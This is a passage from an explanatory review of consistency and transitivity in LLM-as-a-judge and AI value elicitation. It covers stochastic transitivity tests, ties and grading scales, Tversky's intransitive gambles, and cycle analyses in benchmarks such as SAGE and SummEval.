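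Five of the models were significantly inconsistent for all nine descriptions, and Qwen was significantly inconsistent for four. Qwen failed the fewest tests despite having the largest hotel error, probably because its answers varied so much between calls that the confidence intervals were wide. Its low failure count is therefore not evidence that it was more consistent.

The errors for flights and apartments were small compared with the prices. Flight errors were about $8 to $18, which a system could tolerate if it only needs to choose between clearly different flights. The hotel errors were much larger, from $104 to $247 a night, but the hotel test was also stricter. It had 23 questions for each description and only three rooms whose values could be adjusted to fit the answers, while the flight test had 38 questions and 19 adjustable values.

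Clear reversals between the two types of question were less common, occurring in one to six of the 48 comparisons for each model. In those cases, a system that used item questions to choose between offers would recommend a different offer from one that used pair questions.

Splitting a comparison into smaller steps increased the path disagreements. Ford and colleagues tested this on four paths that changed only an apartment's size or a flight's duration. GPT-OSS's average disagreement rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. This could happen if a model gave slightly too large an amount for each small change, because the errors would add up. All six models showed larger path disagreements with sixteen steps than with two, but four paths are too few to establish a general rule.

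### The assumption about money

Both tests assume quasi-linearity, meaning that an offer's value to a person is the item's value minus its price. A dollar then matters equally whether the person is paying $100 or $1,000, so the assumption leaves out budget limits and the effect of wealth.

A person with coherent preferences can violate this assumption and so fail the pair-against-item test. Suppose a traveller has exactly $300 to spend on a room, and a mid-range room and a luxury room are each worth at least that much to them. They can pay at most $300 for either, so their answers about the individual rooms imply that the two have equal value. But if both rooms were listed at $100, the traveller might pay $150 more for the luxury one.

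This matters most for the hotels, which were listed at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night. A model that allowed for a limited budget could produce some of the hotel error without being inconsistent in any ordinary sense. The assumption is more plausible for small price differences, such as $20 between two flights, so a failure there is better evidence that the model's answers depend on how the question was asked.

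Even if the amounts passed the tests, they could still be inaccurate. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results cannot show which type of question produces answers closer to what people want.

### Coarse scores and conflicting comparisons

Scores and comparisons also conflict when models judge text. For *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) collected answers of varying quality to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 and compared answers in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, the two methods conflicted in 23.32% of pairs.

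A coarse scale causes some of these conflicts. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a judge gave a travel blog post a 62% probability of scoring 3 and a 38% probability of scoring 4. If the judge reports only the most likely score, the post gets a 3, the same as a post that is almost certain to score 3. The probability-weighted average score is 3.38 for the first post and about 3 for the second, which preserves the difference.

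TrustJudge uses this weighted average with a 100-point scale instead of the 5-point one, and it reduced conflicts for the same judge to 14.89%. G-Eval, an older averaging method, had already reduced them to 15.77%, so most of the improvement came from averaging. A pair also counted as a conflict if its scores were equal but the comparison had a winner. Replacing whole numbers with decimals removes most equal scores, so it was almost certain to reduce conflicts somewhat.

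Averaging improves accuracy as well as consistency. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 tests. Averaging usually worked better when the judge answered without first writing out its reasoning, perhaps because reasoning commits the judge to one grade, leaving little spread to average.

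For direct comparisons, the standard method in Wang and colleagues' experiment counted reversals between the two orders as ties. TrustJudge instead adds up each outcome's probabilities from the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose a judge gives A a 60% chance of winning and B 30% when A comes first, and gives A 45% and B 50% when B comes first. The standard method records a tie. TrustJudge picks A, because A's total is 105, compared with 80 for B and 15 for a tie.

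This reduced transitivity failures from 15.22% to 4.40% of sets of five answers, again with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the count included cases in which A tied with B and B tied with C, while A and C did not tie, which can happen even on a single consistent scale. Wang and colleagues report that most of the failures involved ties, so a large part of the improvement came from breaking ties, and true cycles must have fallen by less than total failures did. The judge's accuracy, measured by agreement with the human-checked verdicts, rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.6%.

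### When people's choices and valuations disagree

People also give different answers when they choose between options than when they value each one separately. In a typical experiment, one bet offers a high chance of a moderate prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, called preference reversal, in 1971. Some researchers conclude that people construct their preferences to suit each question rather than having stable ones.

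O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that noise can explain some of these results. Imagine that 60% of people prefer the safer bet and 40% the riskier one, and that each person sometimes answers against their own preference:

| | Share of the group | Choose the safer bet | Value the safer bet more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the safer bet | 60% | 90% | 55% |
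| People who prefer the riskier bet | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Everyone | 100% | 70% | 37% |

Most people choose the safer bet and most put a higher value on the riskier one, even though nobody's preference has changed. This requires only that the amount of noise differ between the tasks and between the groups.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied stricter assumptions about noise to two collections of earlier experiments. In 70% to 80% of the experiments, people seemed to avoid risk more when choosing than when valuing. But only 20% of the first collection and 12% of the second were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

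Noise did not explain everything. The second collection had choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test. Assuming that preferences and noise follow bell curves, the test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The deviations had no consistent direction: people were more cautious in their choices in about half the groups and in their valuations in the other half.

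Noise could account for some of the conflicts in TrustJudge, which came from individual verdicts by language models with random sampling switched on. Ford and colleagues compared average dollar amounts from the same language model and allowed for sampling error, so random variation that averages out to zero cannot explain their results, however large it is.

### When to allow ties

How often a judge declares a tie depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In the human data used in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called 14% to 18% of comparisons between arguments a tie. With one prompt that asked for reasoning, Mistral-7B declared ties in up to 92%. When the prompt included worked examples, the small and medium-sized models that had tied most often no longer did so, but they tended to favour one of the two arguments.

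Ties can also reflect the question more than the items. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 human votes comparing pairs of AI models, 30% to 40% of which were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. If two models correctly name the capital of France, the tie is little evidence of which is better overall. When the researchers stopped adjusting the models' ratings after ties, the ratings predicted later votes slightly better, including votes that ended in ties.

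Researchers should let a judge declare a tie when "equal" is a useful answer, as in a check with identical copies or a system that sends close cases to a person. For measuring small differences, a forced choice repeated in both orders is usually better, because a 60% to 40% split shows a slight preference that repeated ties would not. Researchers should also record reversals, where the verdict changes with the order, separately from answers of "equal". In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, between 24% and 45% of comparisons counted as ties because of such reversals.

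### How many grades to use

A scale with more numbers doesn't necessarily give more precise scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the models' average score and the students' average, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. The best scale also varied with the task. It was 0–10 for MT-Bench and 0–100 for rating how similar two sentences are.

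These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who found fewer conflicts with longer scales. Wang and colleagues increased the number of possible grades, while Li and colleagues tested the range of the numbers. Li and colleagues allowed decimals on every scale, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100.

A 0–5 scale with decimals is a reasonable starting point for separate scores. If the judge model's probabilities are available, averaging over them can recover finer differences. Researchers should keep the same scale throughout, because on MT-Bench the models' scores for the same answers changed noticeably between scales, even after conversion to a common range. A 4 out of 5 from one study is therefore not equivalent to an 80 out of 100 from another.

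## Testing whether the judgements fit a ranking

A ranking leaves no room for cycles, so the simplest test of a judge is to count them. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of these are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, or all three reversed. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time. With more items, coin flips almost always produce a cycle somewhere, because the number of possible outcomes grows much faster than the number of rankings:

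| Items | Pairs | Possible outcomes | Outcomes that fit a ranking | Chance of at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 88.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 97.8% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 99.8% |

Researchers therefore cannot directly compare cycle rates from sets of different sizes. If 30% of sets contain a cycle both in a study with four items per set and in one with six, the judge in the second study is much further from coin flipping. The share of triples that form a cycle is easier to compare, since coin flips give 25% whatever the size of the set.

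A count of cyclic triples can exaggerate how far a set of judgements is from a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe preferences over 102 items, numbered 0 to 101, in which the higher number always wins with one exception. If the exception is that item 0 beats item 2, there is one cyclic triple, which includes item 1. If the exception is instead that item 0 beats item 101, there are 100 cyclic triples, one for each item in between. In both cases, reversing a single verdict would restore the ranking.

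A researcher also learns little about a judge's underlying probabilities by counting cycles among single verdicts. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and A over C 60% of the time each, which fits the ranking A, B, C. If the researcher asks about each pair once, the verdicts form a cycle 24% of the time. If the judge instead picks C over A 60% of the time, its underlying preferences are cyclic, but the verdicts still form a cycle only 28% of the time. To tell these two judges apart, the researcher needs repeated comparisons and a condition that the probabilities must meet to fit a ranking.

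### Three conditions on the probabilities

Let P(AB) be the probability that a judge picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) ≥ ½

This tests whether the judge's majority choices fit one ranking. It ignores how large the majorities are, so 51% counts the same as 100%.

Strong stochastic transitivity also uses the sizes:

if P(AB) ≥ ½ and P(BC) ≥ ½, then P(AC) ≥ the larger of P(AB) and P(BC)

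Every model that places items on a single scale, with the same noise for all items, meets this condition, because A is at least as far from C on the scale as from B. A violation therefore rules out all such models, including the Bradley-Terry model.

The triangle inequality tests whether a mixture of rankings could produce the choices:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

Suppose that 90% of the rankings in a mixture put A above B and 90% put B above C. At most 10% rank each pair the other way, so at least 80% put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. A judge that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, cannot be following any mixture of rankings, even though its majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

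However, a mixture of rankings can produce majorities that form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a dissertation adviser who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to her classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the places ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. She picks A over B on Monday and Friday, B over C on Monday and Wednesday, and C over A on Wednesday and Friday. Each majority is two thirds, and together they form a cycle even though she follows a sensible ranking every day.

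Two thirds is also the highest level such a cycle can reach. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If a judge makes each of these choices 80% of the time, the probabilities add up to 2.4, so no mixture can explain the judge's choices.

| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
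|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | Met | Met | Met |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Met | Broken | Met |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Met | Broken | Broken |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | Broken | Broken | Met |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Met | Met | Met |

The last row describes a judge that flips a coin for every pair. It meets all three conditions, so meeting them does not show that a judge has any preferences.

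Violating strong stochastic transitivity doesn't show that a judge lacks a ranking, either. For example, a judge might give A, B and C fixed values of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, but detect a difference between two items only when their values are more than 1 apart. Otherwise, it picks between them with equal probability. This judge always picks C over A, and picks A over B half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to pick C over B every time, but it does so only half the time.

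Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity on their seven open models with 50 items per task. For each triple, they measured how far P(AC) fell short of the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). For nearly every combination of model and task, the average shortfall was significantly larger than sampling noise would produce if the judge followed a single scale. The models still broke the condition when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed. Some of these violations came from questions about city populations, where a correct ranking exists. The result rules out one fixed score per item with equal noise, but it leaves open whether the majority choices fit a ranking.

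For up to five items, some mixture of rankings fits the observed probabilities if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. With six or more items, the probabilities must also meet further conditions. Instead of listing these conditions, a researcher can have a computer search for a set of weights on all the possible rankings that reproduces the observed probabilities.

### Tversky's gambles and the replies

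The best-known evidence that people's preferences form cycles comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which reports an experiment designed to produce them. It used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00, gamble e offered an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, and the other three lay at equal steps in between. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the prize in figures but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning, and so to pick the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series and the better chance when they were far apart.

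Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's calculation the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked a over e only 15%.

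Another student described following the rule Tversky had predicted. When asked whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Regenwetter and colleagues dispute that these results show intransitive preferences. They argue that Tversky compared the results with the wrong reference distribution. When Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985, only one student's violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test, because a student, like the adviser with three classrooms, could have a consistent ranking at every moment and still produce a cycle overall.

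They therefore tested the triangle inequality. Six of the eight students had choice rates that violated it, but the violation was statistically significant for only one, who was not the student whose choices are listed above. Any ranking can agree with at most four of the five preferences in the cycle from a to e and back to a, so under a mixture of rankings the five probabilities add up to at most 4. The listed student's choice rates add up to 4.10, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce an excess of that size.

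Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. Two sets had cash prizes, and the third had goods such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 combinations of student and set, two violated the triangle inequality at the 5% significance level, both from the same student. Chance alone would produce between two and three such violations.

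The same experiment shows that counting cycles is a poor way to test whether choices fit a mixture of rankings. The person with the significant violations had 29 cyclic triples out of 200 in one set and 46 in the other. Another person had 49, almost exactly what coin flips would give, yet their choice rates fit a mixture of rankings perfectly.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is thin but argues that choice rates cannot settle whether people's choices form them. In one example, a person compares A, B and C in 100 separate rounds, following the ranking ABC in 33 rounds, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34. A second person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds, and the reverse in the other 34. The two people have almost identical choice rates, and both sets of rates satisfy the triangle inequality, even though the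 second person's choices form a cycle in every round.

Birnbaum recommends recording the whole pattern of choices in each round and asking about each pair twice in the same round, so that the rate of careless errors can be estimated from how often answers reverse. For example, an 18% reversal rate implies errors in 10% of answers. In an earlier experiment with 327 people, the estimate from this method was that about 1% were truly intransitive. The drawback is the amount of data required. Choices among five items can form 1,024 patterns, so observing each pattern 25 times on average takes 256,000 choices, while observing each pair 25 times takes 250.

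Researchers also dispute whether a person's repeated choices are independent, as the test by Regenwetter and colleagues assumes. Birnbaum found that 15 of their 18 students made more similar choices in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that Birnbaum's later tests of independence have an unknown rate of false alarms and that the tests' results do not replicate within the same person.

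A more recent analysis supports Tversky's view for a minority of people. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications with newer methods. Weak stochastic transitivity was a poor fit for three of Tversky's eight students, and the triangle inequality was a poor fit for two. Across all five experiments, a model that predicts majority cycles had the strongest support for 41 of the 90 people with full data. The best evidence that these cycles are real is that other choices by the same people predicted them. A model that predicts majority cycles had strong support for 20 of the 29 people the researchers expected to show them, compared with five of the 31 they did not.

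Making each comparison in a separate call removes much of the argument about independence, because an AI judge has no memory of earlier calls. But separate calls also have no "round" in which the judge holds one ranking, so they cannot distinguish between Birnbaum's two people. If an AI judge's choices satisfy the triangle inequality, they look as if they came from a mixture of rankings, but this does not show that the judge uses rankings.

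### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues applied these methods to moral judgements they collected from five language models between January and April 2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each question described two wrongs, each in one sentence, and asked which was morally worse. The wrongs broke seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care). In another, a woman sprays graffiti on courthouse steps (authority).

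Seven wrongs make 21 pairs. The researchers took the descriptions from an existing collection that people had rated for severity. They sorted them into six groups of seven, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair within a group in both orders. Each model therefore produced 12 sets of 21 probabilities, or 60 sets for the five models. The researchers tested each set against three hypotheses:

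| Hypothesis | Requirement | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | The majority choice in every pair follows the ranking | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| One ranking, firmly applied | The model follows the ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| A mixture of rankings | Some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings gives all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 (22%) |

GPT-5.2's choices came closest to fitting a ranking. Ten of its 12 sets fit one ranking, six of them firmly. Nine of DeepSeek's sets fit one ranking, but none did so firmly. No set from Gemini or Llama fit a mixture.

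Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable. However, 60% is far above chance, since coin flips for seven items would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. The models clearly responded to something that orders most of the wrongs, but it may have been severity rather than the moral principles. Within each group, the wrongs differed by up to about a point on a five-point severity scale, and people rated the physical-care example as worse than the loyalty example every time.

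The 22% for mixtures probably makes the models look less orderly than they are. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so they had no sampling error to allow for and counted even a tiny violation as a failure. A model that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only 98% of the time, breaks the triangle inequality even though its ranking is clear for most purposes. Measuring the size of each set's violation would separate cases like this from serious inconsistency.

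Reversing the order of the two wrongs often changed the outcome. In eight of the 30 combinations of model and severity group (27%), the choices fit a single ranking in one order but not in the other. For mixtures, the same happened in five (17%). In 26 of the 30 (87%), the ranking or the list of violations differed between the two orders. This last figure is strict because it counts even a swap between two neighbours in a ranking of seven, but some of the changes were large. In one group, Grok ranked the physical-care example as the worst in one order and as the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six groups and DeepSeek for one, while the other three models never did.

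Position bias alone can make judgements fit a ranking well when each pair is shown in only one order. If a fixed list determines which item comes first in each pair, a judge that always picks the first item produces a perfect ranking that matches the list. Swapping the items in every pair reverses that ranking.

Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning and read the probabilities from the first token of each answer, so the study measured only the choices the models make without reasoning. Nobody knows yet whether their choices would fit a ranking better after reasoning. For every model, the labels "1" and "2" together held at least 98% of the probability on average, so the models would rarely have answered with anything other than a choice. The method also excluded Claude, because its developer does not make these probabilities available.

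### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of AI values do, and ran the tests again. The averages of four of the five models, all but Llama, now fit both one ranking and a mixture of rankings. In all four, physical care ranked first and loyalty last, as they did for most people in an earlier experiment, and no other principle's rank differed by more than one place between models.

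None of Gemini's 12 sets fit a mixture, although their average did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Seeing only the averages could therefore mislead someone into concluding that these four models share a stable, human-like moral ranking.

Suppose a judge sees each pair in two orders. In one order, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each. In the other, it makes each opposite choice 80% of the time. No mixture of rankings fits the choices in either order, but averaging the two orders gives 50% for every pair, which meets all three conditions.

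For mixtures, averaging can only help. The average of several mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings, so averaging never turns a set of good fits into a bad one, but it can turn bad fits into a good one. For majority choices, averaging can mislead in both directions. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | Ranking A, B, C |
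| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | Ranking B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | Cycle |

An averaged ranking can still be useful because it describes which wrongs a model tends to judge worse over a range of cases, with much of the effect of order removed. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots wins more often over hundreds of requests needs this kind of average. But the average is poor evidence about how the model will judge any one case, where a user sees a single answer to a question asked in a single order.

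### Running a test

A researcher should choose the hypothesis before collecting data, because the same judge can meet one of the three conditions and fail another. To report a ranking of majority choices, the researcher needs to test weak stochastic transitivity. Bradley-Terry scores require a test of strong stochastic transitivity, and the claim that a judge switches between several consistent rankings requires the test of mixtures.

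The test should cover all triples together. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise studies that look for one expected cycle and ignore the rest, since even five items allow 20 cyclic triples. They also criticise studies that test each pair separately, which raises the risk of a false positive.

Each pair needs repeated calls in separate conversations, unless the judge's probabilities are available directly. Pairs close to 50% need the most repeats, because the majority in a small sample is often wrong. If a judge follows the ranking A, B, C but picks the higher item only 55% of the time, the observed majorities form a cycle about 22% of the time even with 21 calls per pair.

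The researcher should run the test separately for each combination of prompt and order before pooling the judgements. If the judgements fit a ranking only after pooling, the researcher should report this and give the results for each condition. They should also compare the rankings between conditions, for example with a correlation, to distinguish a swap of two neighbours from a complete reversal.

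Reports need to give the size of the failures as well as their number. Size can be measured by the average shortfall, which Chawla and colleagues used, or by the largest excess over the triangle inequality's limit. Statistical significance does not measure size, because a trivial departure from a ranking can be significant with hundreds of calls per pair, and a large one may not be with only a handful.

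For the same reason, finding no significant violation in a small sample proves little. Suppose a judge's preferences truly run in a circle and are equally strong at each step. The table gives approximate figures for a test of whether the three probabilities add up to more than 2, at the 5% level:

| Strength of each preference | Chance of detecting the violation with 20 calls per pair | Calls per pair for an 80% chance |
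|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 25 |
| 75% | 38% | 60 |
| 70% | 13% | 400 |

Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test, with 20 choices per pair, would detect 76.6% of violations. They averaged over 1,000 sets of choice probabilities picked at random from those that no mixture of rankings could produce, so the average includes many violations much larger than real judges are likely to show.

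The choice of items matters as much as the number of calls. Tversky gave 36 other students three versions of the gambles and looked for the same pattern, in which students chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning when comparing the extremes. Thirteen students showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together. A judge that passes on one set of items may therefore still form cycles on another.

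## Finding out why AI judgements form cycles

An AI judge whose preferences form a cycle may be making random mistakes, favouring answers shown in one position, or changing its criteria between comparisons. These causes can produce cycles that look the same, but they need different remedies. For example, repeating each comparison reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the judge compares two answers on accuracy and the next two on style.

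### Six possible causes

| Cause | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Random error in single verdicts | Cycles disappear when the majority of several independent calls decides each pair |
| Nearly equal items | Votes split close to half and half, and the cycles involve neighbours in the overall ranking |
| Position bias | Verdicts reverse when the items swap places |
| A standard that shifts from pair to pair | Written reasons name different criteria for different pairs, and one fixed criterion removes the cycles |
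| Several attributes, weighed differently in different pairs | Firm cycles remain under a fixed rubric but disappear when the judge compares one attribute at a time |
| Several rankings within one model | Repeated calls disagree, and the choice rates stay within the limits for a mixture of rankings |

These causes can act together. Noise and position bias affect judgements most when items are nearly equal. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed more cycles when the models it compared were similar.

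The last three causes are easy to confuse. Suppose three answers differ in accuracy, clarity and brevity:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on more attributes picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time, so repeating the comparisons doesn't remove the cycle. A judge that picks one attribute at random for each comparison produces the same cycle in its majority choices, but makes each choice only two thirds of the time. That is the highest rate a mixture of rankings can reach for all three choices at once.

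A judge with a shifting standard can also produce a firm cycle. It might prefer A to B and B to C for accuracy, but C to A for clarity. Telling this judge to use only accuracy would give the ranking A, B, C. The judge that counts attributes would still produce a cycle if told to apply its rule more carefully, because the rule itself causes the cycle.

A judge that compares answers on several attributes can produce cycles only if its rule ignores the size of some differences, as counting the attributes on which each answer is better does, or if its weights change from pair to pair. If the judge adds up attribute scores with fixed weights, each answer has a single total, and totals always form a ranking.

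### Repeating the comparisons

Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If only the verdict on A and C is wrong, the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A. This has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. If that verdict is right and the other two are wrong, the cycle runs the other way, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. Cycles therefore appear 9% of the time. For any error rate *e*,

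P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

Now suppose the judge compares each pair five times and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five verdicts are wrong, which happens 0.86% of the time. The formula then gives cycles in about 0.85% of triples. In 1,000 triples, a researcher would expect about 90 cycles from single verdicts and eight or nine from majority verdicts. If 60 cycles remained under majority verdicts, independent errors at this rate could not explain them.

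Repeating a comparison removes only errors that vary between calls. A judge that has learned a wrong date will probably repeat the mistake, and a judge at temperature zero will repeat most of its mistakes. These fixed errors can look random to a researcher who asks about each pair once, because they are scattered over many pairs.

Repetition also removes few cycles when items are nearly equal. With an error rate of 45%, five votes per pair lower the cycle rate only from 24.8% to 24.1%. A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle with three unanimous 5–0 votes only about once in 16,000 triples, so even a few such cycles among several hundred triples point to a cause other than chance. If all five calls used the same order, the cause may be position bias, and a researcher can check this by repeating the comparisons in both orders.

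### Order effects and shifting standards in SAGE

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues introduced SAGE, a test of consistency that needs no human ratings. It has 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers in the hard set, so they are closer in quality. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts, and may declare ties.

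SAGE reports two measures. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Feng and colleagues tested 13 models, including these four, and a group of people:

| Judge | IPI, easy | TOV, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard |
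|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 1.49 | 33.1% | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 |
| People | 14.5% | 2.24 | 33.2% | 6.52 |

Every model was much less consistent on the hard set, as the explanation based on nearly equal items predicts.

For these models, TOV mostly measures conflicts between the two orders rather than cycles. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. This minimum accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, and 6.54 of the 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat.

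The small remainder limits how often Gemini's stable verdicts could have contradicted one another. Changing a stable verdict takes two changes, one for each order, so an average remainder of 0.33 means that stable verdicts had to be changed in at most about one question in six. The unstable pairs may still form cycles that the calculation misses, because it counts each pair in whichever direction best fits the ranking.

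The instability that IPI measures combines position bias with random variation, because SAGE calls the model once in each order at its default temperature. Feng and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. If each model's errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority vote of the three would lower instability on the hard set to about 14%, ignoring ties. The actual rate was 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for the best single model. The models therefore seem to be unstable on many of the same pairs, either because the answers in those pairs are nearly equal or because the models share a position bias.

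The human results are not directly comparable. Twenty graduate students judged answers to 50 questions from each set, and different people judged the two orders of a pair. The 33.2% therefore includes disagreement between people and doesn't show that any one person was inconsistent.

Feng and colleagues also suspected that judges change their criteria depending on the answers they are comparing, which the researchers call situational preference. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. On the hard set, this reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that was unstable on 40% of pairs would still be unstable on about 34%.

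A shifting standard may explain part of the inconsistency, but a rubric could also help by making the judge reason about the question first. gpt-oss, for example, became more consistent when it reasoned for longer. A useful control would have the judge write a new rubric for every pair. If that worked as well as a shared rubric, the benefit would not come from keeping the standard fixed.

### Where cycles occur in summary comparisons

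In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) looked for cycles in four models' judgements of texts from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. They used 30 documents with eight summaries each, which gives 28 pairs and 56 triples per document. The four models compared every pair three times on each of four criteria, including coherence and fluency.

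On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents contained at least one cycle. The highest share for any judge and criterion was 67%, for Llama-3.1-70B on fluency.

A low rate per triple can produce a high rate per document because each document has 56 triples. To see whether random error could account for both figures, suppose that each document has one true ranking and that the judge makes errors equally often on every pair. The error rate that matches the observed share of cyclic triples then predicts how many documents should contain a cycle:

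| Judge, on coherence | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle, predicted | Documents with a cycle, observed | Most cyclic triples in one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 16% | 33% | 2 of 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 26% | 47% | 4 of 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 38% | 50% | 8 of 56 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 60% | 50% | 17 of 56 |

For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, cycles appeared in about twice as many documents as predicted, with fewer cycles in each. Errors in comparing summaries of similar quality would produce this pattern, because reversing two summaries that are close together in the ranking creates few cycles. The differences for Qwen and Mistral could be due to chance, since there were only 30 documents.

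Mistral's judgements on its worst document, by contrast, show no sign of a ranking. They contain 17 cyclic triples out of a possible 20 for eight items, while coin flips would produce 14 on average.

Gupta and Kumar call the cycles "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another. Both descriptions can be right if the errors are random but occur mainly where summaries are hard to tell apart. The results for fluency support this, since nearly all the summaries were fluent and fluency was one of the two criteria with the most affected documents. Position bias may also have contributed, because three calls per pair cannot be split evenly between the two orders.

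### The case for random error

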